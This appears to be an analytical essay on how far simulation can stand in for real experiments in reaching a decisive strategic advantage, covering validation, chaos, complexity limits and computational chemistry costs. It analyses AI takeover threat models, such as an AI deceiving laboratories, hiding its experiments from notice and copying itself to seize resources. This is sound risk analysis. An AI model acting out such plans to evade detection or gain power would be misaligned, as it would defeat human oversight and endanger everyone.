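# How Far Simulation Can Replace Real-World Data in Reaching Dangerous Strategic Capabilities

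## The question and the terms it needs

Computer simulation lets people study a system without building it or disturbing it. Car makers simulate crashes before testing real cars, and meteorologists simulate the atmosphere to forecast the weather. Some accounts of how artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe go much further, assuming that a sufficiently advanced AI could design weapons, plan military campaigns or predict its opponents mainly by computing, with few experiments and few observations of the world. Chemists, roboticists, military analysts and economists have gathered evidence relevant to that assumption for decades, mostly for other purposes.

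The best-known example comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. In his scenario, an AI with internet access designs proteins, has commercial laboratories make them, and gets an unwitting person to combine them into a microscopic factory that builds self-copying machines. The machines spread through the atmosphere into people's bloodstreams, then kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, reasoning that a smarter mind might well find something better.

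A reply posted that same month, *Contra EY* (2022), points out that the scenario assumes, without saying so, that the design works with hardly any trial and error. It instead predicts decades of laboratory work, done mostly by humans because an AI running on stationary computers has no hands. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* also grants that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be impractical, and infers that an AI able to build it must transfer skills it learned elsewhere. Both sides therefore agree that real attempts take substantial resources, but they disagree about how many of those attempts computation can replace.

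### What the advantage would consist of

The feared outcome is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". This means a lead in capability large enough for its holder, which might be a state, a company or an AI, to overpower all opponents. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives this advantage depends on the time and place, since one that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Domination can also require more than destruction, because the winner may have to withstand later attacks. An AI that killed everyone and perished with them would have caused the catastrophe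 without holding a decisive strategic advantage.

For a state, the obstacle is nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use a similar criterion to distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue rivals but still has to fear their missiles, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer does. They list several technologies that might bring a monopoly closer, including sensors that reveal submarines, tracking of mobile missile launchers, and missile defence good enough to stop any surviving missiles. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets a stricter working test, under which the holder must have both the ability and the plausible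 political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

The capabilities at issue are therefore new weapons, military planning, the prediction of opponents, and the science behind all of these. Simulation may replace real-world data for some of them and not others. A missile shield depends largely on physics and engineering, and its builders can try parts of it on a test range. Whether a government would fire back after losing its capital depends on a few people in a situation that has never occurred, so there are no records of it. The expectation that AI will deliver novel weapons is common enough that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats it as part of a doctrine. According to Pimpale, critics reply that a "wonderweapon" may require physical experiments as well as intelligence, and may not work when first used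 outside the laboratory.

### Simulation, data and tests

Simulation means running a model of a system on a computer, or having people act it out as officers do in a wargame, to learn how the system would behave. Real-world data are measurements of the system itself, from new experiments or existing records. Most models contain some numbers that theory does not supply, such as the grip of a tyre on a wet road. Calibration adjusts those numbers until the model's output matches known data. Validation tests the model against real data that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate it. Validation is needed as well as calibration because a model with enough adjustable numbers will match almost any record, including the chance variation in it.

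An out-of-sample forecast is a prediction of data that the modeller has withheld from the model or that do not exist yet. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates both kinds. Humanity receives a grid of 256 rows, coded in the flickering of stars, and tries to work out what it depicts. Researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows, then score the students' theories on the other 224. Everyone regards the complex theories fitted to the whole grid as probably worthless. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and one of the two leading theories fails almost at once. A forecasting exercise is a blind test when organisers withhold the measured answers until all the predictions are in, which also guards against modellers fooling themselves.

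Predictive validity is how well a model's output matches outcomes it had not been shown. It comes in degrees and needs a yardstick. Suppose a weather model misses tomorrow's temperature by 2 degrees on average. That sounds good until someone tries the rule "same as today" and misses by 2.5. A common measure of skill is

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ error of the simple rule),

which here comes to 0.2. The model has removed a fifth of the error, and a model with a skill of zero or less has added nothing to the simple rule.

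A model that predicts well for one purpose may be useless for another. The US Department of Defense's definition of validation, reproduced in AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation*, requires a model to represent the real world accurately "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". The economist Leigh Tesfatsion, in *Empirical Validation and Verification of Agent-Based Models*, divides validation into four checks, written for simulations in which many individual actors follow rules: whether the inputs are realistic, whether the processes inside the model resemble the real ones, whether the output fits the data used to set the model up, and whether the model forecasts data that the modeller withheld or that arrived later. A model can pass the first three checks and fail the fourth, which a weapon designer or a general would care about most because both need to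 know what will happen in a case that nobody has tried.

### Three claims that often run together

The claim that "AI could do it in simulation" can mean at least three things, and people regularly cite evidence for one of them to support another.

The no-data claim, the boldest, is that a powerful enough mind could work out how the world behaves from almost no data. Yudkowsky comes close to it in *That Alien Message*, where he supposes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity among its candidate theories after three frames of a falling apple. The claim is true in a few domains. As *AGI Ruin* points out, AlphaZero surpassed human knowledge of Go by playing against itself, without learning from any human games. But its simulator was exact because the rules of Go specify the game completely, and we have no such complete rules for proteins or armies.

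The existing-data claim is that an AI with everything humanity has already measured could manage without new experiments. The 2022 scenario needs this to be true, or something very close to it. One commenter under *Contra EY*, who thought the essay too pessimistic about AI, still granted that an AI appearing in 1760 would need many experiments to learn the basics, which a modern one could learn by reading. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the claim in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is general relativity, which already explained a recorded oddity in Mercury's orbit before the eclipse test of 1919. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, likewise predicts that AI researchers will rework old data and,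 in some fields, including materials science and biochemistry, use simulations instead of physical experiments.

The fewer-experiments claim is the most modest. Experiments continue, but better thinking makes them fewer, faster or more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for results, and compare the situation to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, so the whole errand goes only 2.5 times faster. In general, if a share p of a project speeds up by a factor s and the rest does not, the project as a whole speeds up by

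1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

If two thirds of the time is spent travelling, even instant travel would make the whole trip only three times as fast. Yudkowsky and Soares think this comparison is too pessimistic, because thinking can also shorten the time in the shop. An AI might find a quicker test, run many tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is right.

AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure program that Yudkowsky cites in support of the scenario, shows why the claims need to be separated. It learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it shows what can be done with existing data but is not evidence for the no-data claim. How many experiments it saves on a new design is a separate question.

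Whether simulation eliminates new experiments or only reduces their number also matters in practice, because experiments take time and equipment, and other people may notice them. A commenter under *Contra EY* expected AI to speed up research a good deal if humans cooperated, but thought that a need for secrecy might be "a big constraint". Reducing the laboratory trials needed for a weapon from five thousand to fifty would greatly help a government with its own laboratories, but fifty may still be too many for an AI in hiding.

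### Four ways a simulation fails

Sometimes a model leaves out a mechanism that matters. A cake recipe perfected at sea level, for example, doesn't account for lower air pressure, so the same cake rises too fast and collapses at high altitude. Such an omission is hard to spot from inside the model, because the model is still consistent without the missing mechanism. The omission can also be an interaction between parts that are each correct. For this reason, *M&S for T&E Guidance 3.0*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, advises testers that checking every component matters less than making sure that the components and their surroundings together represent the real system.

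Missing facts are a different problem, because they can remain even when the theory is sound. A plumber who knows how water behaves in pipes can still drill through one if nobody kept a drawing of the wall. More computing will not help much, because someone has to look or find a record left by someone who did. Much military intelligence consists of such facts, and opponents try to hide them.

A simulation can take too much computation to be useful, even when the theory and the facts are both known. A perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless if it takes a week to compute. To sharpen a forecast, meteorologists divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes. Halving the width, depth and height of each box gives eight times as many boxes, and the calculation must usually advance in time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold. Three such halvings increase it about four thousandfold.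 Modellers then use approximations, which introduce their own errors. One example is density functional theory, the standard shortcut for computing how electrons behave in molecules and materials. Faster computers and better methods reduce computing time, though nobody can promise by how much for a given problem.

The last failure appears when someone uses a simulator to search for the best design or plan. An optimiser, which is any procedure that tries options and keeps the highest-scoring, may find a flaw in the simulator instead of a real solution. In a racing game, for example, a player might set a lap record by slipping through a badly drawn barrier, a trick that would wreck a real car. Such flaws can be tiny. Tesfatsion warns that a computer adding 0.05 twenty times can get a total other than 1, and lists a paper by Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts in which rounding errors filled a model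 of land use with "ghost" agents, visible to some parts of the program and not to others. Those errors arose without anyone searching for them. A search through millions of designs will tend to land on whatever the simulator overrates, and a stronger optimiser makes this worse unless somebody checks its winners against reality.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A simulated victory is weak evidence by itself. The economist Robert Marks wrote in a 2007 paper included in Tesfatsion's list that simulations can prove existence but not, in general, necessity. One run shows that an outcome can follow from the model's rules, but not that it must or that the rules are right. The records relevant to this question provide stronger evidence, but nearly all of them describe what present-day people and programs have managed. A more capable AI might do better, particularly where cost was the obstacle,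 and less so where the facts were missing.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Limits that bind any intelligence, such as information the data do not contain | How close a real project would come to those limits |
| Accuracy benchmarks | The size of a method's errors on systems with known answers, and the price of reducing them | Its errors on systems unlike those in the benchmark |
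| Blind tests and laboratory follow-up | Predictive validity without hindsight | Whether a device made of many such parts would work |
| Transfer trials | Whether a skill learned in simulation works in the physical world, and how much real practice it still needs | Performance against an opponent who adapts |
| Comparisons of combat models with real wars | Whether a model reproduces a known result, and with how much adjustment | Much about the next war, since wars are few and modellers usually know how they ended |
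| Experiments on human decisions | How closely simulated people match real ones, on average | What one leader will do in a crisis |
| Forecasting records | Skill against a simple rule over many predictions | Skill on events too rare to leave a record |
| Programmes that gave up physical tests | How far old test data and simulation can stand in for new tests | Whether a newcomer without the old data could do the same |

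## Arguments from theory: can thinking and simulation replace experiments?

Nobody can test how much a mind far beyond ours would work out by thinking, because no such mind exists yet. People on both sides of the question argue from the history of science, from mathematics, and from the details of particular plans. Thinking has replaced many experiments in the past, mostly where somebody had already made the relevant measurements. Mathematics sets some firm limits, though fewer than critics of AI-takeover scenarios often suppose.

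### The case for substitution

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online material for If Anyone Builds It, expect extra thinking to replace some of the experimenting. Where old observations don't contain the answer, a clever experimenter can replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones run in parallel. If each quick test gives the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict of 21 tests is right about 97% of the time. But if all 21 use the same contaminated chemical, they share the error it causes, and running more tests with that chemical won't correct it.

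An experimenter can also change many variables at once and work out their separate effects afterwards, which helps when analysis is easy and laboratory time is scarce. Alternatively, it can skip the test and build a device that works under all ten of its best guesses about how the world works. This is feasible for one unknown. With three independent unknowns and ten candidate values for each, the device has to work under a thousand combinations, unless the designer finds a design in which the unknowns hardly matter.

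Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would find designs that don't depend on precise measurement. He told the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who quotes him in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, that one molecular structure might work only if its builder measures it precisely, but that a smarter designer would choose another, "more robust to uncertainty", that clicks together like Lego. A commenter under *Contra EY* argues similarly that if the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% either way, a machine can apply 10% more. Engineers routinely use such safety margins, which reduce the precision a designer needs. But choosing a margin still requires data about how large the errors can get. Somebody has to know that the variation is 5% and not 50%, and engineers usually know this because they have broken a lot of samples.

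General relativity is Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical example. When Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, it immediately accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) that Newton's theory left unexplained. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory was clearly correct from then on, and that scientists insist on new predictions mainly to guard against hindsight and cheating. That is a fair point about the 1919 eclipse test. But Einstein already had a lot of data to work with, since astronomers had been timing Mercury's passages across the sun since the seventeenth century, and the physicist Loránd Eötvös had used a very sensitive balance to show that different materials fall at the same rate.

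Einstein also made mistakes on the way to general relativity. In 1911 he predicted that the sun would bend starlight by half the amount that the finished theory gives. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used a draft of the theory to calculate Mercury's drift and got 18 arcseconds. He later listed the mismatch with the observed drift among his reasons for abandoning the draft. Old data did replace a new experiment, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, partly by helping to show that a very good physicist's theory was wrong.

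Their account of satellite navigation, in which GPS satellites carried one clock programmed with Einstein's theory and one without it, is slightly wrong. The hedge was a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground, aboard a test satellite launched in 1977. They left it off for about three weeks, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on. The hedge let them launch before they had settled the question, but they still settled it by measuring.

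Clever people sped up the Human Genome Project by finding faster ways to measure the genome, not by deducing it. The project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. The "complete" sequence of 2003 lacked about 8% of the genome, which researchers filled in only in 2022, using machines that read longer stretches of DNA.

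Space probes come closer to what an AI planner would want, since engineers can't tinker with the hardware after launch. They think harder beforehand, and they pack a probe with general-purpose instruments so that they can try new experiments without building a new spacecraft. They also shake probes on test rigs, bake them in vacuum chambers and draw on earlier missions. After Pioneer 10 measured the radiation around Jupiter in 1973, engineers toughened the electronics of the Voyager probes, which launched in 1977. Controllers still corrected the probes' courses in flight.

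Of these examples, only general relativity supports the claim that existing data can be enough. The genome and the probes support the weaker claim that good thinking reduces the number of experiments needed and makes them faster.

### Knowledge as the bottleneck

Lee thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess. The rules of chess, like those of Go, are fully known, so faster computers and better algorithms keep making chess programs stronger. For inventing a machine or running a campaign, he argues in Understanding AI, knowledge matters at least as much as computing power. He imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 would teach her little more. To get past that frontier, someone has to try things, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb's filament.

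Lee returned to the subject in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. A reader picked out the key claim, that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes a similar argument about information missing from existing records, such as skills that people have never put into words and properties of objects that no video shows. It argues that "a computer can't learn from what isn't there", even though better algorithms learn faster from the data they have.

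I would not lean too hard on Edison, though, and neither should Lee's readers.

The 1,600 trials reflect how little anyone knew about filaments as well as how complicated filaments are. A good theory of how carbonised fibres conduct and burn might have ruled out most of the candidates. The student's case is also limited because she exhausts only one subject. No human has read all of chemistry, metallurgy and biology, and some answers may lie in combinations of findings that no single reader has made. But papers omit failures and practical techniques, and some report results that other laboratories can't reproduce. An AI could catch some of these errors by checking papers against one another, but someone would have to repeat the work to find the rest.

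Another reader of Lee's essay objected that programs have also mastered games with hidden information, such as the strategy game StarCraft. But those programs practised on the game itself, so their simulator had no errors to discover.

*Contra EY* concludes from the time past inventions took that an AI would need at least 30 years to do without human labour. Its examples of fast development, such as the American P-80 jet fighter, which was designed and built in 143 days, all relied on decades of earlier work. Inventions with little to build on took much longer. The Wright brothers needed 4 years to fly, and it took another 23 years for aircraft to be mass-produced. Messenger-RNA vaccines took 36 years from first synthesis to mass manufacture.

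These intervals include years when hardly anyone was trying. A commenter makes this objection about submarines, for which the essay counts 63 years from a working prototype to the first sinking of a warship. The essay also counts 40 years from Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before the bomb. The list is still decent evidence that new technologies take longer than improved ones, but its intervals are unreliable estimates of how long they take.

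*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by the AI researcher Kaj Sotala, takes a middle position. It starts from research on human experts, which finds that practice produces skill only where people get clear feedback. Weather forecasters get such feedback daily and become good at forecasting. Intelligence analysts have a poor record, and they face a different puzzle each time and may never learn whether they were right.

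But feedback can come from existing records as well as new experiments. Chess players improve by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it, and then looking. Sotala suggests that an AI could do the same with the enormous record of human conversation online, predicting each reply and checking it. He also notes that an AI can simulate chess perfectly, but its simulations of people only reflect its current beliefs about them, so it needs outside data to check those beliefs. Such data are plentiful for ordinary arguments and purchases but almost absent for decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

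Sotala argues that humans are not near the limit of prediction, citing the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The contest used the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5. In the first year the best participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37. These scores are equivalent to giving every actual outcome a probability of about 65% and 57%. In the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to about 81%, though on new questions. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead.

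Since at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on the work, Sotala infers that large gains in foresight may not require considering many more factors. That seems right for questions a year or so ahead. But he also cites Tetlock's finding that accuracy on geopolitical questions falls towards chance at three to five years, and the contest provides no evidence that a better forecaster could extend that horizon very far.

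### What no amount of thinking can add

A simulation works out what its inputs imply. This can teach people a great deal, since they rarely know everything that their own assumptions imply, but the output contains no measurement that the inputs lacked. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. Call the unknown state of the world W, the data D, and anything that a computer calculates from the data f(D). Then

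I(W; f(D)) ≤ I(W; D),

where I stands for the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. No calculation, however clever, can extract more information about the world than the data contain. If the data leave a thousand possibilities equally likely, the best first guess will be right one time in a thousand, whether the guesser thinks for a second or a century.

The theorem applies to every intelligence, but people often learn far less from their data than it allows. Galileo drew Neptune in his notebooks in the winter of 1612–13 and took it for a star, more than two centuries before astronomers discovered the planet. A more perceptive reader of those notebooks might have noticed that the "star" moved, but no one could have found Neptune's moon Triton in them, because Galileo's telescope was too weak to show it.

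Facts about a particular case often can't be deduced from theory. The laws of physics don't determine, on their own, which impurities are in a certain block of silicon or which password someone chose. If the password is the name of a childhood cat, and a stranger named the cat, even a perfect model of the owner's personality won't predict it. An intruder might still gather the missing data by asking the owner or finding the name in an old letter, or might avoid the need for it by getting in without a password.

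Chaotic systems set a limit of another kind. In such a system small errors grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different outcomes. If errors double every period T, an initial error e₀ grows after a time t to

e₀ × 2^(t ÷ T),

and a forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerable size E, which happens at

t = T × log₂(E ÷ e₀).

Making the first measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by T × log₂ 1000, or about ten doubling times. If errors double every two days, that is 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds only 40. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements averaged, so a thousandfold gain in precision takes a million times as many measurements. Weather forecasts gain even less from added precision. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow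 faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

Useful prediction is still possible in a chaotic system. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Commenters under *Contra EY* add that a planner can avoid relying on chaotic details and can make small adjustments along the way. For example, a child can cycle a mile by watching the road and correcting the steering, although nobody could compute in advance the handlebar movements needed to ride it with closed eyes. Each look is a new measurement, though it takes little effort. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that has to run unobserved from start to finish, but a much smaller one to a planner with sensors and time to react.

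### Hard in general, or hard in this case?

Critics often add that the necessary calculations would take too long even with perfect data, but much of this argument rests on unproved assumptions or on the limits of today's methods.

Mathematicians have proved that for any reasonable time limit there are solvable problems that no program can solve within it. Nobody has shown that designing a weapon is one of them. A long comment that *Contra EY* endorses relies instead on the difference between P, the problems that computers can solve quickly, and NP, those whose solutions they can check quickly. Most experts believe that some NP problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption of the same kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many results about hard problems had relied, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts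 in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

Even a proof that P differs from NP would apply only to the worst cases. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that no shorter one exists. That instance had structure they could exploit. Another commenter under *Contra EY* argues that this matters for weapons and machines because a designer can choose which problem to solve. An AI could stick to designs that are easy to simulate, for example by avoiding proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicts badly.

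How far that freedom goes is an empirical question. An opponent in the same thread replied that chemists can't predict even some fairly simple reactions and often search for catalysts by trial. A participant who simulates materials for a living said that exact simulation is impossibly slow but that approximations work quite well for many purposes. Both can be right. For example, no current method guarantees 1% accuracy for the band gap (the range of energies that electrons can't have) of an arbitrary material, but a rough value may be enough to reject a thousand bad candidates.

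The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues more broadly in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to follow every step. To illustrate this, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change by a simple rule. The network continued the simple patterns correctly but got the complicated ones only vaguely right. This result shows a limit of one network with about 800,000 parameters. The general claim rests on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, which is a conjecture.

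Wolfram also says that every such system contains "pockets" of regularity that permit shortcuts, and that most successful science and technology relies on them. Engineers choose gears and circuits partly because their behaviour is easy to work out. Irreducibility is also no obstacle when a computer can simulate the steps faster than the real system carries them out. It matters for plans that depend on something complicated and slow to simulate, such as the human body or an economy.

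Hard problems are also not reliable protection, because a strategist only needs better foresight than its opponents, and limits that affect both sides may leave the stronger one just as far ahead. In chess, for example, no program plays perfectly, because the full game is far too large to search. But Understanding AI gives the chess program Stockfish a rating of 3545 and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. By the standard formula, that gap would leave Carlsen with less than 2% of the points.

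### Plans with many steps

A computational physicist who criticized the scenario in *AGI Ruin* divided it into five steps: deceiving the laboratories, designing proteins that make a first tiny factory, getting that factory to build a better one, producing a weapon, and using it on everyone at once. He asked whether an AI could carry out each step within the first few tries and almost without experiments. He thought the first step was easy and the second unlikely. The third would probably go wrong at times, but mistakes there would have minor consequences. He thought the last two probably could not be worked out by computation, and he estimated a more than 99% chance that at least one step would fail this test.

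Moderate doubts about the individual steps are enough to produce a number that extreme. If the first step is certain and the other four each have an independent 32% chance of being feasible, all five are feasible about 1% of the time. The critic calls his judgments guesses, and their reliability depends on his knowledge of each field, which he says is limited outside physics. He also says that his analysis doesn't rule out world domination.

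A long plan can easily fail even when each step is likely to work. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, all five will succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Being able to retry failed steps raises this chance a lot.

| Chance that one try at a step works | All five steps, one try each | Up to two tries each | Up to five tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 95% | over 99.9% |
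| 50% | 3% | 24% | 85% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% |

Retries help so much because a planner who fails at the third step has to repeat only that step. Two complete, independent plans, each with a 59% chance of success, give an 83% chance that at least one works, compared with 95% for a single plan with one retry per step. But a retry is possible only if the planner notices the failure, survives it and can change something. An open attack may allow just one attempt. If the last step gets a single try at 90% and each of the others gets two, the plan's chance of success falls to 86%. The table also assumes that tries are independent, but if they all rely on the same wrong theory of proteins, they will keep failing for the same reason until an experiment reveals the error. Dependence between steps can also help the planner. If one good theory makes all five steps work, the chance for the whole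 plan may be close to 90%.

Readers of the critic's argument raised a different objection, that showing a task is intractable within one model of the situation only means the AI has to step outside that model. They compared this to computer security, where attackers have broken mathematically sound ciphers by timing how long the machine takes to encrypt. The designers had proved the system safe only against the attacks they had thought of. Another commenter, under *Contra EY*, argued that an AI doesn't need to solve every hard problem to take over the world.

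The critic answered that people could use this reasoning to defend any plan. If someone proposes that an AI could kill everyone within a minute with a gamma-ray burst, and a physicist shows that it couldn't, replying that the AI would think of something else is no evidence that a working plan exists.

Both arguments have merit, and they are compatible. The failure of one plan is little evidence that others will fail. Ten independent plans, each with a 5% chance of working, would give a 40% chance that at least one works. But an alternative plan is evidence that thinking and simulation can replace experiments only if it needs few experiments itself. Many ways around a hard calculation rely on real-world measurement, such as timing an attack on a real machine.

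### What changes if experiments are necessary

An AI that needed experiments could still be dangerous, but according to the same critic, its plan would take longer, include mistakes, and give people more chances to notice it.

The delay depends less on the number of experiments than on how many must wait for earlier results. A commenter quoted in *Contra EY* says that a complex chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a factory that already has the right machines. Suppose a project needs 50 prototypes at 14 weeks each. Making them one after another takes over 13 years, while making them in five rounds of ten takes 70 weeks. Greater intelligence helps in choosing what to test in each round, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But the first round still takes 14 weeks unless someone builds a faster factory, which also takes time.

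A planner that can't compute an exact answer in time has to use a rough one, and some rough answers will be wrong. Experiments catch many of these errors before they matter, so a plan with fewer experiments is quicker but more likely to fail.

For an AI acting in secret, being noticed may be the worst of the three. If each experiment has an independent 1% chance of giving the project away, the chance of discovery is 39% over 50 experiments and above 99% over 500. Retries make each step more likely to work, but they also make it more likely that somebody stops the plan, which the table leaves out. The critic concludes that watching for suspicious experiments could be a valuable safety measure. That conclusion depends on the 1% figure, and an AI that hides its tests among the ordinary work of a busy laboratory might face a far smaller risk each time. *Contra EY* itself expects an AI to spend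 decades running complex experiments with full human cooperation, supposedly to raise living standards.

A government or large company, by contrast, already has laboratories, test ranges, trained staff and records of past failures, and it needn't hide that it does research. Lee argues in Understanding AI that armed forces and weapons makers know a lot about manufacturing weapons and are unlikely to share it with a rogue AI. With that knowledge, they could probably make good use of an obedient one. Rival states might notice a weapons programme without being able to stop it.

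### A route that needs numbers more than new science

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, argues on his blog Cold Takes that an AI might win without new technology, which the whole dispute assumes it would need. He supposes that AIs are only about as capable as people and that, for whatever reason, they work together against us. Training such a system would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

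The copies could earn money, rent more computers, recruit human allies, and get control of property where nobody could easily switch them off. Karnofsky expects people to do much of this for them, by putting AIs to work throughout the economy and perhaps in charge of robots and weapons. He lists weapons research among the things the copies might do, but his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough, because existing technology might suffice if they held enough territory, equipment and computer systems.

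This weakens any reassurance people might take from the limits of simulation, because a plan that uses proven equipment needs few experiments to find out whether the equipment works. Hundreds of millions of copies would still need data centres and electricity, which are hard to hide, and the AIs would have to coordinate without too many of them giving the plan away. The number of copies also depends on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it, a ratio Karnofsky takes from Cotra's estimates. The copies would still have to learn how particular companies, armies and officials behave, but they could learn much of that in the jobs people had given them.

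## Accuracy against cost in computational chemistry

Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons in atoms and molecules in 1926. In principle, its solutions give the strength of a bond, the colour of a crystal and the speed of a reaction. Paul Dirac wrote three years later that physicists knew the laws behind all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty lay in solving the equations. They are still so hard to solve that chemists must choose between quick methods that may give wrong answers and more accurate ones that may take too long. This choice largely determines how many experiments a computer can save someone who wants a new drug, a better battery or a new weapon.

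### Too many numbers to store

The Schrödinger equation describes electrons with a wavefunction, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others, and nobody can solve the equation for one electron at a time.

Suppose a computer stores the wavefunction on a coarse grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 in all. Storing it takes 1,000 numbers for one electron and a million for two, one for each pair of positions. Each further electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so making room for one more takes about ten doublings of the computer's memory. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and need 1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers, about ten thousand times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable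 universe. Many of these entries repeat because electrons are interchangeable, but removing the repeats still leaves more than 10⁶⁰. The repeating unit of titanium dioxide, the pigment in white paint, has 76 electrons and would need 10²²⁸ numbers before removing repeats.

This rules out storing the full answer, but chemists usually want only the energy, a single number that most of the 10⁸⁴ arrangements hardly affect. How well they can estimate it without the full answer depends on the molecule and the quality of the approximation.

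### The ladder of methods

Most high-accuracy methods start from Hartree–Fock theory, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. This misses correlation, the tendency of electrons to avoid each other from moment to moment. Second-order Møller–Plesset theory (MP2) adds a first estimate of correlation between pairs of electrons. Coupled cluster with singles and doubles (CCSD) treats pairs much more thoroughly, and CCSD(T) adds an estimate for groups of three. Full configuration interaction (FCI) includes every arrangement of the electrons within a chosen set of orbitals, the functions used to build the wavefunction. The result is exact for that set, though a small set may describe the molecule badly.

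Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density, the average number of electrons near each point, so the grid above needs only 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the density determines the system's lowest energy, but their proof doesn't give the whole formula. One term, the exchange-correlation functional, remains unknown, and Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) count hundreds of approximations to it in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*.

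The scaling in this table follows *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues, 2025). The errors are rough figures for ordinary molecules made of light elements, and N is the size of the system.

| Method | Main approximation | Cost | Gain in size from 1,000 times more computing | Typical energy error, kcal/mol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Guesses the exchange-correlation term | O(N³), or O(N⁴) for "hybrid" versions | 10 times, or 5.6 | 3 to 8 |
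| MP2 | First estimate of pair correlation | O(N⁵) | 4 times | Several |
| CCSD | Leaves out groups of three | O(N⁶) | 3.2 times | Several |
| CCSD(T) | Estimates groups of three | O(N⁷) | 2.7 times | About 1 |
| FCI | None within the chosen orbitals | About 4ᴺ | 5 more orbitals | Only that of the orbital set |

Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computation needed by 8 with the least demanding kind of DFT and by 128 with CCSD(T). *The Convergence Frontier* (Ansari, Feniou and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit of CCSD(T) at roughly 20 to 50 atoms. The limit for FCI is far lower. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the largest FCI calculation by 2024 was for propane, which has 11 atoms, and it used the smallest standard set of orbitals.

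These exponents describe the standard version of each method, and chemists have developed versions that lower some of them. Electrons at opposite ends of a large molecule barely affect each other, so a program can ignore most distant pairs. In 2013, chemists used this shortcut to run an approximate CCSD(T) calculation on crambin, a protein of 644 atoms.

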